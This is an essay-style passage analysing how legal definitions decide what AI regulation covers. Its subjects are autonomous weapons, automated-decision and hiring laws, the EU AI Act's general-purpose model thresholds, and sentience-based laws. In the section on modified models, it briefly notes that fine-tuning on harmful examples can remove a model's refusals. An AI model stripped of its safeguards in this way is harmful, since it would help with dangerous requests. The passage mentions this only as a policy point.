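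The DMV challenged Tesla's advertising but not the software's classification. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for software that Tesla had described to its regulator as driver assistance. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and dropped the threatened suspension.

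### Definitions of autonomous weapons

Governments have a stronger reason than car makers to word definitions carefully, because theirs will bind their own armed forces. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) found 12 definitions from states and international bodies. The definitions differ most over how much a machine must do before it counts as autonomous.

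A 2012 US Department of Defense directive set a low bar for autonomy. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* reports that the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department's 2023 revision refers only to an "operator", but Sari (2026) points out that it defines an operator as a person, so dropping the word "human" doesn't change the meaning.

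The UK's 2018 definition required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". China's 2018 definition listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

Some warships are defended by a gun that, once the crew switches it on, finds incoming missiles by radar and aims and fires by computer. The American definition covers this weapon, but the British one excludes it because the gun does not understand anyone's intent. The gun also fails at least three of China's five conditions, since the crew can switch it off, it fires only at objects that match a set profile, and it does not learn. A manufacturer could take a far more capable weapon outside the Chinese definition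 by fitting an off switch. The Chinese definition also requires that a weapon kill regardless of its targets. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a ban limited to such weapons would add little.

A state with a demanding definition of autonomous weapons can support a ban while giving up almost nothing. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the British government's statement that it had "no plans to develop or acquire such weapons". The campaign group Article 36 objected that this could sound progressive without limiting the weapons Britain built. France went further and wrote into its definition that the weapons "do not currently exist". China took a narrow definition to the international talks, although its armed forces had used a much broader one in 2011, covering weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

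Taddeo and Blanchard argue that the attention paid to hypothetical machines comes at the expense of weapons already in development. A ban on weapons that nobody can recall would still have some value, since there is a case for regulating a technology before it exists. The UK has since changed its position, and in 2023 it joined the United States and four other countries in a paper describing weapons that, once activated, need no further input from an operator to "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", as quoted in European Security & Defence's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2024).

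### The UN talks of 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the characterization covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

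The group chose the word "capable" deliberately. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair says that the text does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed, and that the group considered proposals to make it do so but did not adopt them. A few days earlier, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland had warned that the words "designed to" would open a loophole. A manufacturer could say that it designed a drone to wait for a soldier's approval even if the drone could attack without it. The EU AI Act does use "designed to" in its definition of an AI system, but the phrase causes less of a problem there because the Act's threshold for autonomy is so low.

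Delegates argued longer over how much a human may decide before the weapon stops being autonomous. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, treated a weapon as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. The 2026 text added an exception for a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The characterization therefore excludes a missile that an officer fires at a column of tanks she has located, but it covers a drone she releases to attack any tank it finds in a valley, because the drone selects the tanks.

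Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan thought the exception too wide. Ireland argued that the operator's original judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer and further a weapon flies. For example, an ambulance may have joined the targeted column by the time the missile arrives. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a human had chosen each one. The chair kept the original word order and put his explanation on the record, so the limit on the exception depends partly on a statement outside the text.

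A test based on capability can also cover too much. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated". The final text requires only that they operate together. The chair said the meaning was the same, but EJIL: Talk! questions whether it is. Modern forces connect many sensors and computers to many weapons, and any of them might contribute to an attack. Read literally, the text could make a sensor that is not itself a weapon count as part of one, and states might then have to give it the legal review that the laws of war require for new weapons.

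States could accept this breadth partly because the text is not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterization was descriptive and created no new obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors the laws of war, wanted the characterization to stay this broad, but argued in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the accompanying rules were too weak. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer included a provision limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

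The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others were able to block the mandate because the parties decide by consensus. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. A better-worded definition would not have met either objection, so the definition was no longer the main obstacle.

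Even the broad characterization leaves out software that recommends targets to a human. SIPRI, a peace research institute, notes that some participants think such decision-support systems raise similar legal and humanitarian concerns. If an officer spends a few seconds approving each target on a machine's list, a human has intervened, so the weapon then used does not count as autonomous. Laws on automated decisions have had to deal with this kind of quick approval for years.

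### "Solely" in European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and authorisation by law. Read literally, "solely" lets a company avoid the article by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities said early on that token approval is not enough and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, though outsiders can rarely tell whether this requirement is met.

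The EU's Court of Justice faced a different version of the problem in the SCHUFA case, which it decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused credit asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete some of its data about her. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision about her.

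The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its main reason was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so. The court thus kept the word "solely" but applied it to an earlier step, the calculation of the score, where no human took part.

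The ruling leaves lenders and agencies to work out what "draws strongly" means. One could look at how often a bank departs from the score. If it refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score is presumably decisive, while 600 refusals would suggest that other factors also matter. The refusal rate is useful but not conclusive evidence, because a careful loan officer would also rarely depart from a very accurate score.

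### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool without a recent bias audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law covers tools that use a broad range of techniques, including anything "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", but only if they "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

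The city's rules narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer gives a software score 30% of the weight and an interview 40%, the tool is outside the law, even though its score will decide between two candidates who interviewed equally well. Employers set the weights themselves and don't have to show them to anyone.

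Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

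The 95% figure probably includes some employers that are violating the law, but others may not use such software. Some may use it but have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that their recruiters keep enough discretion to stay outside the definition. Others may have posted an audit that the students did not find. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these explanations apart. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them.

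Some evidence suggests that part of the explanation is that employers are breaking the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that city officials had already checked. The officials had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. This suggests that the law is weakly enforced as well as weakly worded. To identify the remaining cases, the city could require any employer that uses screening software but considers itself exempt to file a short statement explaining why, much as the EU AI Act requires of providers that claim an exception from its list of high-risk uses.

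### Workday's proposal and Colorado's two laws

Workday, a large supplier of hiring and personnel management software, supported a narrower test. In March 2024 the news site The Record reported that the company was promoting bills in several states that would apply only where a tool was a "controlling factor" in a decision. California's legislature had already considered a bill with that phrase in 2023, but it died in committee.

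A "controlling factor" test would spare employers from auditing every program that touches a job application, but almost any employer can say that a recruiter controls the decision. Workday, which proposed the test, has itself maintained that its customers make the hiring decisions, while defending a discrimination lawsuit over its screening software. A law with this test might therefore not have covered Workday's best-known product.

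Colorado chose a broader test in 2024. Its AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. An AI-generated factor was substantial if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, whether or not a human was involved.

The 2024 act never took effect, so its "substantial factor" test was never tried in practice. In a December 2025 order, the president criticised the law as excessive. The large AI developer x.AI sued in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the challenge (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May the governor signed a replacement, which applies from January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

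The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The 2024 test required only that the output could alter the outcome. Colorado therefore moved from capability to actual effect, the opposite of the weapons experts' choice. Actual effect is harder to prove, because it depends on what the employer would have done without the score. The law's examples make this easier, as does its requirement that companies keep relevant records for three years.

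Suppose software ranks 100 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and hires five people. The rules would apply differently to this employer depending on their wording.

| Wording | Source | Does it cover the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated | GDPR Article 22 | Probably for the 80 whose applications nobody read; doubtful for the other 20 |
| "Controlling factor" | Workday's proposal | The employer can argue that the recruiter was in control |
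| Sole criterion, or more weight than any other | New York City's rules | Yes for the first cut; for the final choice it depends on the weights |
| "Substantial factor" | Colorado, 2024 | Yes |
| "Materially influence" | Colorado, 2026 | Yes |

The biggest change in the new Colorado law is the role of human involvement. Under the GDPR, genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The Colorado law instead requires a company to provide human review to a person who has received an adverse decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. A company that adds a recruiter to the process meets part of this duty but is still covered by the law.

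The law has gaps of its own. It exempts tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. But a summary that opens with a gap in employment can lead to an applicant's rejection, just as a low score can. A second exemption covers similar tools only if they produce no ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The first has no such condition, so lawyers for software companies will presumably rely on it. The word "solely" weakens this law less than it weakens the GDPR, though, because here the company has to show that the tool did nothing else.

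### Which wordings held

Tests that depend on a human's absence have done worst. A company can add a person far more cheaply than it can remove the software, and that person may change very little. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call such additions "human veneers" and expect some firms to use them to argue that their products are not autonomous under the EU AI Act. They add that the harm may remain, since people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The "solely" test has survived in Europe because a court was willing to apply it to an earlier step in the decision process. By contrast, the British and Chinese weapons definitions failed because they required abilities or defects that existing weapons do not have.

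Definitions that describe what the machine contributes have lasted better. The phrase "select and engage" was used in a Pentagon directive in 2012 and is also in a UN text that states with opposed interests accepted in 2026. California preserved its permit system by defining test cars so that having a safety driver no longer excludes them. Tesla remains outside the system because coverage still depends on what the manufacturer intends the human to do.

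There is less evidence that these wordings work than their survival suggests. The weapons text does not yet bind any state, Colorado's new test is not in force, and California beat Uber through its control of vehicle registrations. Drafters can still learn from the record to make a law's trigger depend on how the software affects the outcome, and to put any requirement for human involvement among the law's duties.

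## "General purpose" as a trigger in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend largely on a system's intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), officials look for that purpose in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. The developer of a large language model has no single purpose to state, because customers will use the model to draft letters, tutor children and sort CVs.

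Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compare fitting general-purpose models into the law to forcing a square peg into a round hole. The European Commission borrowed the concept of intended purpose from product safety law and had settled on it by February 2020, when it published a White Paper on AI. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, that June. The Commission's April 2021 proposal still relied on intended purpose. Under the proposal, the developer of such a model could argue that it had few duties because it had not intended any high-risk use. A small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have been responsible for training data it had never seen.

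Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers recognised the gap after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. National governments must have noticed it earlier, because the position the Council of the EU published on 6 December already had a separate title on general-purpose AI.

### Three competing terms

The Council used the term "general purpose AI systems" and, according to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), put these systems on the same level as high-risk systems. Parliament's text of June 2023 kept the term but redefined it as a system that people can use in many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". Parliament also added the term "foundation model", for a model trained on broad data at scale and "designed for generality of output". *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* classifies GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and BERT,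 a Google language model from 2018, as foundation models. BERT is small by later standards, so the definition covered far more than the models that had alarmed legislators.

A third term, "generative AI", was common in the public debate. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that Parliament did not make it a separate legal category. It would have been a poor trigger for this purpose because it describes what a program produces, not how many things it can do, and so would cover even a program that only composes jingles.

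Critics had already complained that the drafts did not separate general-purpose systems from other systems. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* proposed asking whether a system has a fixed purpose. But a developer can give almost any system a fixed purpose by stating one in the manual.

The final Act uses only the term "general-purpose", which it applies to both models and systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model, and Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system, which contains such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) shows these categories in a grid, with models and systems on one axis and specific and general purposes on the other. A chatbot is a general-purpose system, and the developer of the model inside it has separate duties.

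### Whether to regulate models at all

Negotiators nearly dropped binding rules on these models in November 2023. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter requirements for more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that they were under pressure from their own AI companies. The three countries proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct instead. Under this code, developers would publish a data sheet on each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

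The governments of Germany, France and Italy argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself (Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). They had a point, because the same model may write birthday verses in one product and reject job applicants in another, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job.

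Their argument is weaker for harms that occur before the model is put to any particular use. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted books has copied them whether or not anybody later uses the model to screen applicants. The argument is also weaker when the last firm in the supply chain cannot fix the fault. Gstrein and colleagues report that Parliament wanted developers to address problems such as language bias early, whatever the final application, because a flaw in one model can recur in every product built on it.

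Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties. Only providers of models with systemic risk have the heavier duties to assess and reduce risks. The code that the three governments wanted remained as a voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they meet these binding duties.

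### How many tasks make a model general

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can "competently" perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

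"Significant", "competently" and "wide" are merely vague, but "distinct" is contested, because people disagree about what counts as one task. A program that translates between any two of the EU's 24 official languages performs one task, translation, or 552 tasks (24 × 23) if each direction between each pair counts separately. Conversely, one can describe everything a chatbot does as a single task, continuing a text.

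*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) treats the meaning of "distinct tasks" as the central question and assesses four approaches to it: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence (abilities that appear without the developer having aimed at them). One proposal it records would require a system to perform a range of tasks, for example ten or more, that the EU had officially recognised. An official list would end the argument over how to count tasks, because officials would already have divided them. But those officials would have to decide whether translation is one task or several, and each task they added could bring more models under the law even if the models had not changed.

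Recital 98 of the Act suggests a test that does not require counting tasks. Under it, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". A self-supervised model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without labels from people. The test is easy to apply but too broad if read literally. A large weather model can learn by predicting the next state of the atmosphere from past records, so it would fall into the same category as ChatGPT.

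### Measuring generality directly

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes testing abilities instead of counting tasks. It starts from psychologists' theories of human intelligence, lists 14 abilities, and reduces these to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators would score a model in each domain, taking account of question difficulty and human performance, and combine the four scores into one measure of generality.

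This approach makes the translation puzzle less important, since 552 language pairs draw on much the same abilities. The difficulty is now how to combine the scores. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth, and the pass mark is 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.70, so the model counts as general. The geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, is 0.52, so the model barely passes. The harmonic mean, which penalises them more heavily, is 0.30, so the model fails. No formula can settle whether a model with one severe weakness is "general", which the wording of Article 3(63) also leaves open.

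Burden and colleagues examine all three averages but do not choose one or set a threshold. They call their procedure a "gold standard" and designed it to stay relevant for only about two years. It would be hardest on small developers, who would have to run a battery of tests to find out whether they had any duties.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

Testing also requires agreement on what to test. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Trained parameters need other software to feed them input, and that software changes what they can do. A language model that is bad at arithmetic becomes good at it when its developer connects a calculator. If the calculator counts as part of the model, the same parameters may be general in one product and narrow in another. Burden and colleagues think evaluators should look beyond the bare model, but they do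 not specify how far.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, many of which described a model only as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture (the structure in which the parameters are arranged), while a system adds at least an interface for input and output. Under this definition, retraining changes the model, whereas adding a search tool or a filter changes only the system.

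Companies and courts have used the boundary in real disputes. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition built on billions of photographs, argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database. Sun and colleagues concede that differences between privacy laws largely explain why Clearview had to leave some countries and not others. A Chinese case is better evidence that the boundary matters, because there the boundary determined who was to blame. The court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material, and placed the fault in the app, not the underlying model.

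The EU has a practical reason to distinguish clearly between a general-purpose model and what firms build around it. The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so it needs to know whether the model's provider or a firm that built something around the model is responsible for a fault.

### The Commission's numerical test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain an "indicative criterion" with two parts, because the Commission decided in July 2025 that it could not list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general. The developer must have used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model, a hundredth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The model must also be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission singles out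 language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

It derived the number from recital 98. For many language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Compute thus combines the recital's two quantities, the size of the model and the amount of data, in a single figure.

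The compute threshold, which reflects both model size and training data, can contradict the recital's figure of one billion parameters. One of the Commission's own unnamed examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another is above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens. The Commission also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an acceptable estimate could put the 600-million-parameter model below the threshold.

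Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and treated a model above it as general-purpose unless its provider showed otherwise. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its original examples came from universities and non-profit groups, and it did not consider those models typical of the ones the law should cover. So the threshold reflects the Commission's view of who should have duties as well as its view of which models are general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models, and possibly another 126, that were still trained with enough compute to meet the higher threshold.

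Mayer Brown still gave the threshold as 10^23 in July 2026, and that year's amendment to the Act did not change the definition in Article 3(63).

### What the number settles

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the criterion is "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose because it can do a wide range of them.

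The Commission gives eight examples of models that remain outside the definition despite 10^24 FLOP of training, ten times the threshold. Two of them, for chess or video games and for weather or physical systems, fail the criterion because they generate neither language nor images from text. According to the Commission, the other six meet it. These models transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair images, compose songs and make sound effects. (The image sharpener should arguably have failed, since it works from an image.) The Commission excludes all six because they perform only a narrow set of tasks. In most of its hard cases, then, the outcome still depends on the contested property of generality, and the compute threshold only determines who has to argue about it. Technology's Legal Edge objects that "significant generality" remains undefined.

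Even so, the proxy makes the law much easier to apply. Developers plan their compute before they start training, so they can estimate early whether they will have duties, and two engineers with the same records should reach similar figures. Most cases are easy to decide. For example, a chatbot trained on web text using 10^24 FLOP is covered, and its provider doesn't need to count the tasks it can perform. The basic duties are also fairly light, so wrongly covering a harmless model burdens its provider less than it would under the high-risk rules.

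The main drawback of a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes a poorer measure of generality over time. Developers keep getting more ability from each operation, so the models just below the threshold become more general every year. The Commission expects to revise its approach as technology changes, and it may later use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The threshold is also not legally binding. If a case reaches the EU's Court of Justice, the court will start from the Act's wording about generality and tasks, so a provider that stopped at 9 × 10^22 FLOP could still lose.

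Outsiders also cannot yet easily check the figures. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* complains that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

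### Models that someone else has modified

Many firms train an existing model further, or "fine-tune" it. The Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, with a threshold for the further training of one third of the compute used to train the original. A firm that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and new data, but if the model has systemic risk, the firm must meet all the duties of that tier.

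Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that retrains the whole model would exceed the threshold of one third of that compute only after using more than 3.3 trillion tokens of its own. A typical fine-tuning job might use 100 million tokens, about one thirty-thousandth of that amount. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

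If the firm does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. In the example, the firm's limit would fall by a factor of 60, from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the original developer kept that figure secret. Small firms therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, but the developer has little reason to supply it.

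Compute is also a doubtful measure of how much a model has changed. A short round of training on harmful examples can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, while a long round on text similar to its original training data may change little. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests directly comparing the abilities or individual answers of the two versions. It also considers proxies such as compute and data, but calls for empirical studies of how well they predict changes in behaviour. The Commission supports its one-third figure only with an "expectation" that this much training will make a significant difference.

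### Four models

The following cases show when a model's classification depends on the compute threshold and when it depends on the wording of Article 3(63). The compute figures for the chatbot and the coding model are invented.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the numerical criterion? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 10^24 FLOP | No, it generates neither language nor images from text | Outside |
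| Speech transcriber | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Outside, if it can only transcribe |
| Small distilled chatbot | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | No | Disputed, probably inside |
| Coding model "for coding only" | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, code counts as text | Inside, unless it is really limited to a narrow set of tasks |

**The weather model** is the easiest case, because both the criterion and the Commission's example exclude it. Its developer may adapt it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of storms, which a meteorologist would count as separate tasks but most lawyers would count as one. The difference matters little here, since the general-purpose rules were not written with forecasts in mind.

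The speech transcriber meets the criterion but falls under the exception for narrow models. That exception fits a model that only turns recordings into text. The case for exclusion is weak if the developer builds the transcriber on a language model and it can also summarise a meeting, translate the summary and answer questions about it.

A distilled chatbot shows how the compute threshold can miss a general model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A chatbot with a billion parameters, trained this way on 2 trillion tokens, needs 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, even if that was a thousand times more. Yet the chatbot may summarise, translate, tutor and write simple programs, and a model of this size, trained on so much data, appears to count as general under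 recital 98. Its provider would probably see that it falls below the threshold and conclude that it has no duties. The Commission could reply that the chatbot is one of the exceptional general models below the threshold, but it would first have to find the model and test it.

Whether **the coding model** is general purpose depends on whether the provider's stated purpose matters. A stated purpose carries considerable weight under the high-risk rules, but Article 3(63) refers to what a model is capable of. Most coding models are trained on ordinary prose as well as code, and can explain a contract or draft an email if asked. A filter that blocks such requests would not help the provider, at least under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, because the filter is part of the system and leaves the model's abilities unchanged.

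The provider may have made the coding model by fine-tuning another company's general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that such a model is still general-purpose after specialisation, because it relies on the same broad internal representation. The Commission's one-third rule would then usually leave the duties with the original developer. If one company did both the original training and the fine-tuning, the Commission regards the result as the same model, even if it is labelled "for coding only". Conversely, a company might, for example, present an education product as a general-purpose model to avoid the high-risk rules.

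## Consciousness and sentience as triggers

Consciousness is the capacity for any experience. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. People can watch a language model perform tasks, even if they disagree about how many it performs, but they have no comparable way to observe whether it feels anything.

Laws deal with consciousness and sentience in three ways. Some protect beings because they are sentient. Others declare that AI is not sentient, or that it cannot be a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name, as a company can. A growing number regulate chatbots that seem human without deciding whether they have any experience.

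### How the UK decided about crabs

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm animals as sentient beings. The government must answer each report in Parliament within three months. The Act defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod mollusc (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and any decapod crustacean (such as crabs and lobsters), so no official has to judge whether a particular animal can suffer. Although sentience is the reason for the law, its trigger is membership of a biological group, which a zoologist can easily determine.

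The bill originally covered only vertebrates. The government asked a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to review the evidence on the two groups of invertebrates. The team drew on more than 300 studies and applied eight criteria, such as whether the animal has pain receptors connected to the parts of its brain that combine information, and whether it seeks painkillers when injured. It was highly confident that octopuses met seven of the criteria and that true crabs met five. Scientists had studied some of their relatives much less, but the team recommended covering both groups entirely, and the government added them in November 2021. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation.

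The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 both creates a standing committee and lists the animals that qualify, and the list makes the Act easy to apply. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a Regulatory Review essay against American laws that rule out AI personhood, overlooks the list when it praises the UK for creating a committee "rather than legislating which species qualify".

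A list works for animals because members of a biological group share most of their anatomy and cannot change it. We can therefore learn something about all crabs by studying a few species, and the findings will still hold in ten years. But AI developers release new models every few months, sometimes with a different architecture, and no accepted classification groups models by the features that matter for sentience.

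### Why nobody can yet do the same for AI

Scientists do not agree on what makes a system conscious. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a stage of limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, which software could do. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that, if this theory is true, language-model agents either are already conscious or could easily be made so. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes and effects inside a system, and a conventional computer has almost none of the right kind, whatever program it runs. Other researchers think that consciousness requires a living body. The same agent can therefore be a serious candidate for consciousness under the first theory and be ruled out by the other two.

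Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues proposed the most detailed method for assessing AI systems for consciousness in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They derived 14 "indicator properties" from several theories of consciousness, including four from global workspace theory. An assessor looks for these properties in a system's architecture and processing, and does not rely on the system's statements about itself. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one with many of the indicators. The systems they examined are now several generations old.

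The method depends on which theories the assessor accepts. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted as a working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and so left out integrated information theory, which denies this. One can write the assessor's overall estimate as

P(conscious) = Σ P(theory) × P(conscious | theory),

where the sum runs over the rival theories. Suppose an agent has a workspace, and two experts agree that it is 80% likely to be conscious if global workspace theory is true and certainly not conscious otherwise. An expert who gives that theory a 60% chance of being right arrives at 48%. Another who gives it 10% arrives at 8%. The two agree about every engineering fact, so further inspection of the agent would not bring them closer together. A law that covered systems with at least a 10% chance of being conscious would apply according to one expert and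 not the other.

Behaviour is the main evidence of sentience in animals, but it is weak evidence in language models. A hermit crab that receives electric shocks inside its shell is slower to leave if the shell is a good one, which suggests that it weighs something like pain against something it wants. The crab cannot have learned this from descriptions of pain, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of how people behave when they suffer, as Kristin Andrews and Birch point out in *What has feelings?* (2023). A model can reproduce that behaviour whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem, although the model need not intend to deceive anyone. In a 2024 experiment, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, told language models that some moves in a points game would cause them pain, and several models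 gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. Such a trade-off would count as evidence of sentience in a crab, but the models may only have been reproducing the way people avoid pain in their training text.

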